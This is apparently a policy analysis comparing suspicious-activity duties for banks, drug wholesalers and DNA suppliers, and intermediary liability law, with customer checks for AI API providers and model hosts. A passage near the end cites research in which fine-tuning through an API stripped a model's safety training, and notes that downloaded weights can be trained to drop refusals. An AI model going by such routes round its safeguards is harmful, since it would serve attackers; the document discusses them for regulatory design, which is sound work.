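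After more than half a century, the United States cannot say how much crime its bank reports prevent. GAO found no comprehensive government-wide data on what investigations into illicit finance achieve, and asked the Justice Department to develop a method for producing them. The department was building on the information system of its organised-crime task forces, but it closed those task forces in 2025, so better data may be slow to arrive. Other countries also rate poorly. According to FST Media, the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets the international standards, rated 97% of 120 countries as having low to moderate effectiveness at preventing money laundering and terrorist financing in the private sector. These ratings are assessors' judgements and do not measure how much money criminals launder.

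### Why do banks report too much and close accounts?

A bank that fails to report a criminal may face an enormous fine, while a needless report takes only some staff time. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, in three cases. Compliance officers who are unsure therefore tend to file, which is known as defensive reporting. The Egmont Group (2026), a network of the national units that collect such reports, found that defensive or poor-quality reports make it harder for those units to produce intelligence that investigators can act on, particularly when the reports come from businesses outside finance. This is a reason for caution about extending the duty to technology companies, which have even less practice at reporting.

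The number of suspicious-activity reports banks file is a poor measure of their vigilance, as cannabis banking shows. Many US states allow cannabis businesses, but federal law has long treated their income as the proceeds of crime, so banks file reports on customers who are doing nothing unusual. According to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025), about 80% of the filings on such businesses record only that the customer is in the trade, and about another 13% record that the bank has ended the relationship.

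Banks could write better suspicious-activity reports if they learned which ones had helped, but they mostly don't. In 2022 GAO found that law enforcement agencies largely did not collect data on their use of the reports, so FinCEN could not give banks comprehensive feedback (ABA Banking Journal, *Government watchdog*, 2022). FinCEN has tried to fill this gap. Blanco, a former FinCEN director, described a project that used statistics, case studies and interviews to measure how useful the reports are to each group that handles them.

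Estimates of the cost depend heavily on who makes them:

- In the Bank Policy Institute's survey for 2017, the participating banks spent about $2.4 billion on compliance and employed over 14,000 people for it. This includes the cost of complying with sanctions.
- GAO examined 11 banks and put their direct costs for 2018 at anywhere from about $14,000 to about $21 million. These costs came to about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Verifying customers' identities and reporting suspicious and other activity took up more than half of the money.
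- Banks spend an average of 21.41 hours on each suspicious-activity report by the industry's estimate and 1.98 hours by FinCEN's, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. The industry's figure comes from just 15 respondents, as the Bank Policy Institute (2024) told FinCEN, and they included banks with at least $100 billion in assets. Part of the disagreement is probably about how much of the earlier investigation to count.

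GAO's finding about small banks is the most relevant one for AI because a reseller of AI models may have only a handful of employees. A fixed burden would take up a much larger share of its resources than of Amazon's.

Raising the thresholds is an easy way to reduce excessive reporting. FinCEN calculated that doubling them would have cut suspicious-activity reports by 21% in 2018, but law enforcement agencies told GAO that they feared losing intelligence. In September 2026 the Treasury was considering raising the thresholds and giving banks some credit for how long they have known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. This credit seems sensible, because a bank with ten years of records knows much better what is normal for that customer.

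The other defensive response is to drop the customer. If a type of business brings little profit and a lot of scrutiny, a bank saves money by refusing the whole group instead of working out which members are honest, a practice bankers call de-risking. In a 2018 study, GAO estimated that 80% of banks near the US border with Mexico had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk between 2014 and 2016. Some of those customers may well have been criminals, so the figure does not show how many closures were mistakes. But money-transfer firms, charities that work in war zones and small traders who deal in cash have all complained of losing accounts because of the kind of customer they are. Police also lose sight of customers who move to cash or unlicensed lenders. Congress partly recognised the problem in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which requires FinCEN to consider the goal of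 extending financial services to people who lack them.

### Why did wholesalers' reports not stop the opioid oversupply?

A drug wholesaler seems much better placed than a bank to notice suspicious activity. It sells controlled medicines to pharmacies, hospitals and clinics that must each register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). A DEA regulation requires the wholesaler to have a system for detecting suspicious orders and to report any it discovers to the agency. These include orders of unusual size or frequency and orders that depart substantially from a normal pattern. The DEA has also taken the position that a wholesaler must not ship a suspicious order until it has investigated the order and resolved the doubt.

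In *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the DEA's decision to revoke the registration of Masters, a drug wholesaler in Ohio. Masters had a computer system that compared each order with the pharmacy's earlier ones and held any that stood out. The system worked reasonably well, but staff undermined it by releasing held orders without getting a convincing explanation, or by cutting or deleting orders so that the remaining ones no longer exceeded the limit, and they rarely told the DEA. The court accepted that an order that met the criteria was suspicious, and that the company had to report it unless an investigation dispelled the suspicion. A company therefore could not avoid the duty by declining to form an opinion. This duty is stricter than the 24-hour rule for explosives precursors, which starts only when a business considers a transaction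 suspicious.

Wholesalers and other distributors supplied about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills in the United States between 2006 and 2012, according to a Washington Post analysis of DEA records. The Charleston Gazette-Mail reported in 2016 that a single pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people, had received nearly nine million hydrocodone pills in two years. Recognizing that volume as unusual did not require sophisticated software.

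The duty seems to have failed for several reasons. Wholesalers earned money on each shipment, and for years the penalties for not reporting were small compared with their sales. Each wholesaler saw only its own orders, so a pharmacy could spread its purchases over several suppliers and look unremarkable to all of them. A system that compares a pharmacy's orders with its past orders won't flag steady growth, even when the past orders were already excessive. Licensed doctors also prescribed most of the pills, which gave wholesalers a ready excuse for accepting large orders.

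The DEA had the information to correct some of this. Companies had to send it records of their opioid sales, whether or not an order was suspicious, so it could have added up each pharmacy's purchases from all suppliers. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the agency had been slow to respond to the growing abuse of opioids. Its headquarters database of suspicious orders held reports from only a few of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors, because most companies sent theirs to local offices. The DEA also more than quadrupled the production quota for oxycodone between 2002 and 2013.

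Under changes Congress made in 2018, companies now report to a central database, and the DEA has to show them how many other suppliers serve a pharmacy and how much it receives in total. The three largest wholesalers later agreed to pay up to $21 billion to settle lawsuits by states and local governments, without admitting wrongdoing, and to monitor orders more strictly. In 2023 the New York Times reported that pharmacies were running into the wholesalers' new limits and that some patients could not get medicines they legitimately needed. Wholesalers that had once ignored warning signs were now turning away honest customers, much as banks do when they close accounts in bulk.

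### Can companies screen orders for dangerous DNA?

Synthetic DNA is the closest of these cases to AI because the danger lies in information. A laboratory sends a company a genetic sequence, written as a long string of letters, and receives the physical DNA. Nearly all orders are for harmless research. A few sequences come from organisms or toxins that could cause mass casualties, and the company can read the full sequence before it makes anything.

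Screening orders for synthetic DNA has two parts. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and an expert examines the matches, many of which are harmless because related organisms share genes. The company also checks who the customer is, whether the institution exists and whether it has a plausible need for the material. The company needs both checks to judge an order, because a sequence from a dangerous virus is routine for a vaccine laboratory but alarming for an unknown buyer. Many of the large suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members have screened orders under a common protocol since 2009. Companies outside it may do much less, and because careful screening adds cost and delay, companies that do it risk losing business to those that don't.

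The best-known test of this system was made public in 2024 by Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked 38 suppliers for material that good screening should have caught, and 36 supplied it. Because the researchers knew that every order should have been caught, the test provides direct evidence that banking lacks. But it was a single test, and it did not measure wrongful refusals or how suppliers handle other kinds of order. It is also weak evidence of what a well-enforced legal duty could achieve, since most of the screening was voluntary.

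A later study suggests that the software, at least, can improve quickly. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and several suppliers of screening tools reported in *Science* that updated tools flagged on average about 97% of the most worrying sequences in a test set designed with AI. They ran the test on computers and placed no orders, so the results don't show whether companies use the tools properly.

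The law was still catching up at the start of 2026:

- In the United States, a White House framework of 2024 told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. It did not bind suppliers whose customers had no such funding. An executive order of May 2025 called for a replacement within 90 days, and that deadline passed without one.
- In the United Kingdom, the government issued screening guidance in October 2024, which companies follow voluntarily.
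- In the European Union, the Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory. A proposal has no force until the Parliament and the member states' governments agree on it.

So none of the three had a general law in force requiring every seller of synthetic DNA to screen. A government can easily make screening a condition of the research funding it provides, but a buyer who wants to avoid the checks can use other money.

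### What makes a check informative?

Checks seem to separate dangerous buyers from the rest more effectively when a business has a short list of items to look for, few buyers, and a pattern of normal orders to compare against, and when an authority tells it what its reports led to.

| | Banks | Opioid wholesalers | DNA suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of items | No; almost any payment could be innocent or criminal | Yes; listed medicines | Partly; known sequences, but also variants of them |
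| Few buyers | No; most adults and companies | Fairly few; all of them registered | Fairly few; mainly laboratories and companies |
| Normal pattern | The customer's own history, if it is long enough | The pharmacy's history and similar pharmacies | Weak; research orders vary by design |
| Feedback from the authority | Little | Little before 2018 | Little, since most of the screening is voluntary |

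Of the three trades, opioid wholesalers received the most informative orders but failed the worst. So checks and reports work only if the business also wants to act on what it sees, or fears the consequences of not acting, and the authority reads the reports. Sellers of explosives precursors have a short list of chemicals to watch but no register of all professional buyers, which probably puts them between wholesalers and banks.

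Feedback matters partly because it makes up for the other weaknesses. Under one US programme, law enforcement agencies send banks the names of people they reasonably suspect of terrorism or money laundering, and the banks search their records. In fiscal 2025 the agencies sent 1,065 requests covering 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses, about nine for each subject. Because the banks are matching names, they do not have to guess what a terrorist's payments look like. This works only for people already under suspicion, but it imposes far less on everyone else than monitoring every account for unusual activity.

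Sharing information between businesses helps them spot buyers who spread their purchases across sellers. US banks may exchange information about suspected money laundering if they register to do so, and more than 7,200 institutions have registered. Yet only a little over 1% of suspicious-activity reports mention this sharing, so permission alone apparently doesn't lead to much exchange. The opioid reforms went further and had the DEA supply the combined figures itself.

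In volume, API access to AI models is more like banking than like the other trades. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that customer checks at this stage must handle huge numbers of small requests, many generated by programs. API access also resembles DNA synthesis, because the company can read the whole order before filling it. But a DNA supplier can compare an order with known sequences, whereas a customer of an AI model can word the same dangerous question in countless ways.

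## When is an online intermediary liable for what others sell or publish through it?

A government that wants marketplaces and download sites to check their users must first account for the laws that protect these businesses from liability. Legislators in the United States and the European Union designed those laws for websites that host other people's words and pictures. Courts have since ruled on whether the laws also cover listings for pesticides, car software and poisons, and those rulings are the best available guide to how the law would treat a business that distributes AI models.

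### Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025), the section protects a company when three things are true:

1. The company provides or uses an "interactive computer service", a term broad enough to cover most websites and cloud services.
2. The claim is based on information that someone else provided.
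3. The claim would treat the company as the publisher or speaker of that information.

Disputes about marketplaces often depend on the second element. A company fails this element if it is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, treats a company as responsible in this sense only if it contributed directly and materially to what made the content unlawful, so putting an illegal listing into a standard template would not be enough.

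Section 230 generally protects an online service even if it knows that a post is harmful. A federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) that a service keeps this protection after someone has told it about the post. But Section 230 doesn't apply to federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims, and Congress can make further exceptions, as it did for sex trafficking in 2018. Congress could therefore impose a duty on AI intermediaries that applies despite Section 230. A state cannot do this, because Section 230 overrides inconsistent state law. Congress was considering amendments to the section in October 2025, according to a *Brief in Opposition* (2025) filed in the US Supreme Court.

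### The European hosting exemption

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 protects hosts on stricter terms. Under Article 6, a company that stores information at a user's request loses its exemption from liability if it knows that the information or activity is illegal and does not act quickly to remove it or block access. In a claim for damages, it is enough that the host was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. A user's notice can give the host this knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful host to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

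Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general duty on intermediaries to monitor what they store or transmit, or to look for signs of illegal activity. Courts can still issue narrower orders. In 2019 the EU Court of Justice allowed a national court to order Facebook to find and remove copies of a post that the national court had already declared illegal.

The exemption is also meant for fairly neutral businesses. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice held that a marketplace can lose the exemption by taking an active role, for example by helping sellers optimise or promote their offers.

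### Why does marketplace law mostly look at sellers?

Marketplaces still have duties despite the shields. Article 30 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms where consumers buy from traders to obtain each trader's name, contact details, proof of identity, payment account and any registration number before the trader can sell. The platform must make its best efforts to check that the information is reliable, and must suspend traders who don't correct errors in it. Platforms run by small companies are generally exempt.

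The American counterpart, the INFORM Consumers Act, has applied since June 2023. It covers sellers who make at least 200 sales of new goods worth at least $5,000 in total within a year. Marketplaces must collect and verify these sellers' bank, tax and contact details, and the larger sellers among them must also disclose their name and address to customers.

Neither law requires the platform to find out anything about the buyer. That makes sense for counterfeit or stolen goods, because the dishonest party is usually the seller and the buyer needs someone to sue. With explosives precursors, the concern is the buyer, so those rules focus on the buyer instead. AI models mostly resemble precursors in this respect. The authorities can know that a reputable laboratory developed a model and still know nothing about a customer who is using it to write malware. Checks on uploaders would help more on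 a model host, where an anonymous user may post a version of a model with its safeguards removed. But Article 30 would rarely apply there, because most downloads are free and involve no sale between a trader and a consumer.

The US government has tried to enforce at least one legally required buyer check against an online marketplace. Pill presses are legal, but drug traffickers use them to make counterfeit medicines laced with fentanyl. The Controlled Substances Act requires identity checks on people who buy the presses, along with records and reports to the DEA. The DEA's *eBay to Pay $59 Million to Settle Controlled Substances Act Allegations* (2024) says the government alleged that eBay had met none of these requirements for thousands of presses sold through its site. Hundreds of the buyers had also bought moulds for copying real pharmaceutical pills, a pattern that eBay was well placed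 to notice.

eBay agreed to pay $59 million and improve its compliance programme. It was the first such settlement with an e-commerce company, but it established no legal rule, because no court decided whether eBay had these duties or whether Section 230 protected it. eBay "expressly denies" the allegations, according to the Partnership for Safe Medicines' *eBay and the Department of Justice settle over pill press sales*.

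### Why did eBay keep the shield when EZ Lynk lost it?

Eight months later, in September 2024, a federal court in New York dismissed a suit against eBay that raised similar questions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had sued over listings by other sellers, including more than 300,000 for "defeat devices", which disable a vehicle's emissions controls, 23,000 for unlawful pesticides and over 5,000 for products containing methylene chloride, a toxic paint stripper.

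*eBay Isn't Liable for Merchants' Sales of Items That Violate Environmental Laws*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, describes the court's two separate reasons for ruling in eBay's favor. First, the ban on defeat devices applies to those who make, sell or offer them, and the court decided that selling an item requires having either the item or legal title to it. eBay had neither. The court also decided that eBay did not cause the sales by showing related products and sending coupons. Second, Section 230 protected eBay because its automatic messages and payment software did not contribute to what made the products illegal.

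Only one of the two reasons, Section 230, defeated the claim over the paint strippers. The statute on toxic chemicals also covers anyone who introduces them into commerce, and the law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that the EPA had alleged enough to show that eBay did. So a statute can define distribution broadly enough to include a marketplace and still not make it liable if Section 230 immunity remains in place.

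The government dropped its appeal on 24 April 2025, so the dismissal stands, according to Sidley's *EPA Drops Suit Against eBay* (2025). Sidley is a law firm that had defended eBay in an earlier case. Four months later, the same appeals court ruled for the government in *EZ Lynk*, which is much closer to AI because the unlawful thing was software.

EZ Lynk sells a device that plugs into a car's diagnostic port. Drivers can use the company's phone app to download programs called "tunes" from its cloud storage and install them on the car's computer. Independent technicians write the tunes, and many of them disable emissions controls. The trial court accepted that the cloud was an interactive computer service and that the tunes were information. It dismissed the case because outsiders had written the tunes.

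The Second Circuit reversed that decision in August 2025. According to the government's complaint, EZ Lynk had done a good deal more than store files:

- It showed the system before launch to at least two companies that went on to write such tunes.
- It gave technicians free software for making tunes.
- It helped run a Facebook group with hundreds of posts about deleting emissions controls, some of which its representatives "liked".
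- Its support staff reportedly helped drivers who had said they wanted to delete the controls.

The court held that if the government's allegations are true, EZ Lynk directly and materially contributed to the illegal tunes and cannot claim immunity under Section 230. The ruling only allows the case to proceed, as Sidley's *Second Circuit Clarifies Scope of Communications Decency Act Immunity* (2025) explains, and the government still has to prove its claims.

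It's hard to say whether eBay would have lost under this approach. Its tools worked the same way for a defeat device as for any other product, whereas EZ Lynk allegedly helped with the specific illegal use. That distinction seems likely to matter for AI. A site that stores any model a user uploads looks more like eBay, while a site that offers a tool for removing a model's safeguards and answers questions about using it looks more like EZ Lynk. Lawyers at Proskauer also expect the court's discussion of who counts as a developer to matter for generative AI and app stores.

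### What is Amazon liable for?

At least ten lawsuits since 2022 concern people who died by suicide after buying highly concentrated sodium nitrite on Amazon, according to *WA Supreme Court rules lawsuit against Amazon ‘suicide kits’ can proceed* (Halverson, Seattle Times, 2026). The chemical has laboratory uses, and meat producers use a much weaker form. The families allege that Amazon had known about the misuse since 2018, did not require buyers to be adults or businesses, recommended other products that could assist a suicide, and deleted relatives' reviews warning about the chemical. In the United Kingdom, where sodium nitrite is a reportable substance, Amazon already had to control its sale.

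In February 2026, the Washington Supreme Court allowed two of these suits to continue in *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc*. Justice Whitener (2026) wrote for the court that a seller must take reasonable care to avoid the foreseeable harm its sales may cause, and that a buyer's misuse of the product doesn't remove that duty. Whether these deaths were foreseeable is a question for a jury. Amazon had objected that no principle determines how much misuse should oblige a shop to stop selling a product. The court did not supply one, but said that Amazon could still raise its defences later.

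In March, the Ninth Circuit revived another family suit in *McCarthy v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), a nonprecedential decision. It concluded that Washington's statute does not require the product to be defective, which matters for AI because a dangerous model may be working exactly as its developer intended. The case also shows a limit of Section 230. The trial court had held that the section barred a claim about the deleted reviews, which the families did not contest, but their claims about selling the chemical without adequate warnings went ahead. This is probably because deciding which reviews to show is a publisher's job and selling a chemical is not, although neither appeal court analysed the point.

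These cases may be less relevant to pure marketplaces than they seem. According to Justice Mungia's concurrence in *Scott*, the families allege that Amazon itself owned and possessed the sodium nitrite it sent to two of the four people who died.

Possession also mattered to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for recalls. In July 2024 the CPSC ruled unanimously that Amazon was a "distributor" of more than 400,000 products from other sellers, including faulty carbon monoxide detectors and flammable children's sleepwear. Amazon had stored the products and shipped them to customers through its Fulfilled by Amazon service. The agency reasoned that a company with that much control over goods distributes them even if it never owns them. The ruling did not cover goods that sellers ship themselves. Amazon sued in March 2025, challenging the scope and constitutionality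 of the agency's orders, according to the law firm Foley's *The CPSC and Amazon*, so the classification could still change.

### A European court requires checks before publication

In 2018, an unknown user posted an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia. It falsely claimed that a woman was offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number (SCL, *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads*, 2025). She sued and won, but a higher Romanian court cleared Russmedia because it had only hosted the advertisement (Agence Europe, *CJEU rules that an advertising website can be held responsible*).

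The EU Court of Justice disagreed in December 2025. It held that Russmedia was a "controller" of the personal data in the advertisement, meaning a business that helps decide why and how data are used, which gave it its own obligations under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Before publishing an advertisement with sensitive data, a marketplace must check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must verify that the person has explicitly consented. Without that consent, PwC's *ECJ* explains, it must refuse to publish unless another GDPR exception applies. It cannot use the hosting exemption to avoid these duties.

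The Court kept the two bodies of law separate. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU’s Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* describes this separation as well established, while Wilson Sonsini's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces' Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) describes the judgment as a departure from long-standing case law on hosting. Either way, the judgment shows that the exemption does not automatically override a duty that another EU law places on the intermediary itself. A future duty on AI intermediaries to check their customers could work the same way. However, the Court was interpreting a law that protects a fundamental right, and it might be less willing to set the exemption aside for an ordinary safety rule.

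### Is a model's answer information provided by someone else?

Suppose a customer asks a model for working malware and gets it. If a victim sues the company that developed and runs the model, Section 230 can protect the company only if the malware is information that someone else provided.

The company could argue that the model is a neutral tool that combines the user's request with training data written by other people. This argument is fairly persuasive when a model quotes a web page almost word for word, but much weaker when the model writes a new program. In that case, the user only asked for the program, and the model supplied the part that makes it dangerous. That looks like a direct and material contribution under the Second Circuit's test. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, when he remarked that AI-generated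 content goes beyond selecting or analysing what others have written, but his remark was not a ruling.

When a mother sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide, the company relied on the constitutional right to free speech rather than Section 230. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. There is still no settled rule on whether Section 230 protects AI companies, but a company that sells access to its own model would be unwise to count on it.

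The European exemption seems even less suitable because it covers information that a user provides and asks the company to store. The prompts and files in a customer's account may qualify, but the model's answer comes from the company's own system.

A victim suing a company that has lost its shield still has to show that the company broke a duty and thereby caused the harm, which is difficult when a criminal chose to misuse the answer. *Scott* makes this somewhat easier in Washington State if the company knew about similar misuse. In Europe, a company that is not an intermediary when it generates an answer also cannot use Article 8 to resist a duty to monitor its answers, because the article's ban on general monitoring duties protects only intermediary services. Privacy law may still limit what a government can require.

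### Is an inference provider a host?

An inference provider runs models others developed, so it has a better claim to be an intermediary. Whether it is a host in the EU's sense probably depends on who chose the model. If a customer uploads a model and pays the provider to run it, the provider stores the weights at the customer's request, much as a web-hosting company stores a customer's site. But if the provider picks an open-weight model and offers it in its own catalogue, no user asked it to store the model. Cloud catalogues fall between these cases, because the developer supplies the model under a contract but the cloud company offers it as part of its own service.

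A provider that runs a model does more than host the weights. Its processors produce each answer, and it can choose the settings and add or remove a safety filter. In the United States, it could argue that it merely supplies computing power, and that the developer and the user are responsible for whatever makes an answer harmful. That argument would probably be strongest for a company that runs the model unchanged for every customer. It would be weak for one that advertises an "uncensored" version it has modified itself, since the modification contributes directly to the harmful answers.

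The cases on physical goods suggest a similar distinction among AI intermediaries. An inference provider has the model on its own machines and controls each use, so it looks more like Amazon storing goods in its warehouse than like eBay. A gateway that only passes requests to other companies' servers never has the model, so it looks more like eBay. These are analogies, and a court would still have to apply statutes written for other things.

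### Is a model host a distributor?

A model host also keeps a copy of the product and delivers it to the user. Under the CPSC's reasoning, the host would be a distributor if the weights were a physical product such as a hairdryer. But the weights are a file that someone else uploaded, and the hosting exemption covers storing such files. Gorwa and Veale describe model marketplaces as falling into a gap between platform regulation and AI regulation.

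The EU's AI Act defines a distributor as anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI system available on the EU market. Making a system available means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Gorwa and Veale argue that reading this definition to cover a company like Hugging Face would conflict with intermediary law. A distributor of a high-risk system must verify its conformity marking and documents before making it available, and must hold it back if there is reason to think it breaks the rules. Under the Digital Services Act, a host may accept uploads without inspecting them and wait until it learns of something illegal. A site with hundreds of thousands of models can't easily be both a distributor and a host, because checking every upload would come close to the general monitoring that Article 8 of the Digital Services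 Act bars governments from requiring.

The AI Act mostly favours hosts. Article 2(5) leaves the liability rules of the Digital Services Act unaffected. The AI Act's definition of a distributor refers to AI systems, and according to the preamble, a model becomes a system only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A page that offers only weights for download would therefore probably fall outside the definition, while a page with a working demonstration might fall within it. Even then, the distributor's duties apply only to high-risk systems, a category based on uses such as recruitment and medical devices. The ability to help someone attack a computer network does not by itself put a general-purpose model in that category.

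The knowledge condition in the Digital Services Act also does little about dangerous models. A host has to act when it learns that something is illegal, and publishing a highly capable model is usually legal. A host may know that a model can find security flaws and still have no duty under Article 6 to remove it. The main obstacle to making hosts responsible for such models in Europe is therefore the lack of a law against distributing some of them, more than the liability shield itself.

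Product liability law will slightly expand intermediaries' liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It can make a distributor liable for a defective product if the distributor fails to name its supplier within a month of a request. But it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and a model that follows a criminal's instructions is not obviously defective.

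### The incentive not to look

Exempting hosts from liability only while they are unaware of illegal content gives them a reason not to look for it. If a host in the EU searches its files and finds something illegal, it must act or risk losing the exemption. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act adds to the problem, because a host has to promptly tell the authorities only if it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

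In 1995, a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's post partly because it moderated its message boards. A service that moderated nothing had escaped liability four years earlier. Congress removed this penalty for moderation through Section 230, which protects both kinds of service. But this also removed much of the legal reason to monitor users, since a service that ignores their conduct generally keeps the same protection. The EU's Digital Services Act takes a narrower approach. Under Article 7, a host does not lose its exemption merely because it investigates voluntarily and in good faith, but the Act does not excuse it from acting on what it finds.

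Courts can also ask what a company should have known. The privacy group EPIC took this approach in the Washington case. According to EPIC's *Washington Supreme Court Allows “Suicide Kit” Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed* (2026), the group pointed out in its brief that Amazon's extensive tracking of customers contradicted the claim that it could not tell when vulnerable people were looking at these products. The argument would be stronger against a company that already runs classifiers on every request. Its weakness is that a few suspicious prompts among billions will look obvious in hindsight after an attack, and a company that fears this may refuse many harmless customers.

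The precursor rules instead require suitable detection procedures and, in the EU, largely excuse a marketplace that has such procedures but still misses something. This gives a company a reason to look and some protection when it fails, provided that inspectors can tell good procedures from bad ones. AI intermediaries lack another protection that American law gives banks, which are generally immune from lawsuits by customers they name in suspicious-activity reports. Without something similar, an inference provider that reports a customer to the police runs a legal risk it could avoid by not reading the logs.

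## Which differences between physical and digital distribution matter?

At least one paper, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), proposes borrowing the precursor rules for AI. The proposal is a good place to start, but it deals with people and companies that modify models made by others, and leaves out ordinary users and model hosts. To judge whether the precursor approach could cover them too, we need to compare selling a chemical with giving access to a model.

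### What would Williams and colleagues transfer?

The proposal focuses on modification because it can undo a model's safety training. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of examples, and it can make a model answer requests it used to refuse. Williams and colleagues cite a team that covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through its API to follow harmful instructions. Another team found that even harmless training data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

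In an appendix on other industries, Williams and colleagues describe how sellers of explosives precursors must verify a buyer's purpose and report suspicious transactions. They conclude that model providers "might need to implement vetting or licensing" for people who want to modify their models significantly, and might need to report suspicious activity.

Williams and colleagues would give the model provider, as the supplier, the duties of a chemical seller, but they do not carry over the duties of an online marketplace. Someone who uses the model without modifying it would face no check. The appendix does not mention marketplaces' duties, and the paper leaves model hosts to future research.

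The paper also gives examples of how this might work. A provider could refuse a developer who had broken the rules before, although this would require a central register of offenders. It could watch for customers who fine-tune a model on data about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, then report them to the regulator, cut off their access, or both. Williams and colleagues also borrow from food law. Model providers could set safe operating limits, just as makers of food additives must give directions for safe use. Developers could record which model they started with and what they changed, as food businesses must know where their ingredients came from. Together these ideas touch on all six duties, though the customer would keep the records.

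Concentrating on people who modify models seems sensible because they can remove safeguards and there are fewer of them than ordinary users, but it misses criminals who get what they need from an unmodified model by wording their requests cleverly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that verifiable cases of harm from modified models are scarce, partly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. They also acknowledge that many of the duties they suggest for providers would be impractical for open models.

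### After the sale

A wholesaler decides once whether to sell someone peroxide, using what it knows at the time. A company that sells API access can reconsider with every request. If a customer's first hundred requests seem harmless and the next one does not, the company can look back at the earlier ones, question the customer, and limit or close the account. Ansari reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS and found that all four link requests to an account and have at least partial procedures for restricting or suspending customers.

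This strengthens the case for a duty on API access, because the provider can often correct a mistake it made at sign-up. But how far back it can look depends on how long it keeps its logs. Sellers of precursors must keep a buyer's details for 18 months. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it not to store their content at all. Google keeps its logs for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model. If someone spent a year preparing an attack, both companies could have deleted the logs of the early preparation before the attack took place.

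For downloads, the comparison weakens the case. A model host is in much the same position as the wholesaler, except that a chemical buyer may have to buy more later. Ansari also explains why so few controls still work after a download. A user who holds the weights can train away the model's refusals and run it on their own machine, without the provider's filters, usage limits or suspensions. A customer who fine-tunes through an API may also weaken the model's refusals, but the provider can still filter each request and close the account.

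### Quantities and copies

Using a model's weights does not deplete them, and a buyer can give away perfect copies without losing the original. By contrast, someone who gets ten litres of peroxide past a careless seller can make only a limited amount with it, and has to risk another check to get more.

Because any customer can copy and share a downloaded model, a check on downloads has to work for every customer. Suppose, for illustration, that one vetted customer in a thousand leaks the file, whether on purpose or through poor security. With 100 customers, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. With 10,000, a leak is almost certain, and once the file is public, the checks on everyone else achieve very little. Customer checks therefore make little sense for a model that thousands of people download, but more sense when a developer shares weights with a few dozen laboratories. Copying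 also makes the decision to release the weights more important, because nobody can reverse it.

API customers never receive the weights, so copying is much less of a problem. Access is also easier to ration than peroxide, because the provider can cap each account's usage and cancel a stolen password. This strengthens the case for a duty on API access. However, customers can copy the answers, including working malware, and a customer who collects enough of them can use them to help train another model. The provider has to block a dangerous answer before sending it, because closing the account afterwards only prevents further answers to that account.

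### Delivery addresses

A shipment of chemicals needs a delivery address, which helps the seller work out which country's law applies and gives the police a starting point for an investigation. A courier can also check documents at the door. An API customer needs little more than an internet connection and a way to pay, and can disguise their location. Ansari points out that a request may come from one country and go to a company based in a second, which runs it on chips from a third in a data centre in a fourth.

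An API provider has less to check a customer's story against than a chemical supplier does, which somewhat weakens the case for a duty on API access. But the account may be the only thing linking a request to a person, so if the danger justifies any checks, establishing who holds the account matters more than it does for chemicals.

Remote access also helps regulators because a few companies serve customers all over the world, so rules for those companies reach far more people than rules for one country's chemical shops. Ansari adds that much of the world has little influence over how companies train models, and that regulating how models are used may be its only effective leverage.

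The case for duties on downloads weakens further because, even if a host blocks visitors from a particular country, a site elsewhere can offer them the same file. A duty in one country would then mostly move downloads to sites elsewhere, unless the countries where the main hosts operate acted together.

### A general tool

The case for verifying a customer's purpose is weaker for ordinary API access to a language model than for sales of concentrated peroxide. A cleaning firm can explain why it needs peroxide and an accountancy firm probably can't, but either can easily explain why it needs a language model. Honest and dishonest customers can therefore give the same plausible answer, such as writing software.

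A provider can solve part of this problem by blocking certain capabilities for most customers and questioning only those who ask for them. A company that wants a model to find security flaws, for example, has to give a more specific explanation, which the provider can compare with the company's business and past work. The proposal by Williams and colleagues has the same advantage, because a request to modify a model is better evidence of the customer's plans than a request to use one. A host can't block individual capabilities in a download, since anyone who gets the weights gets everything the model can do.

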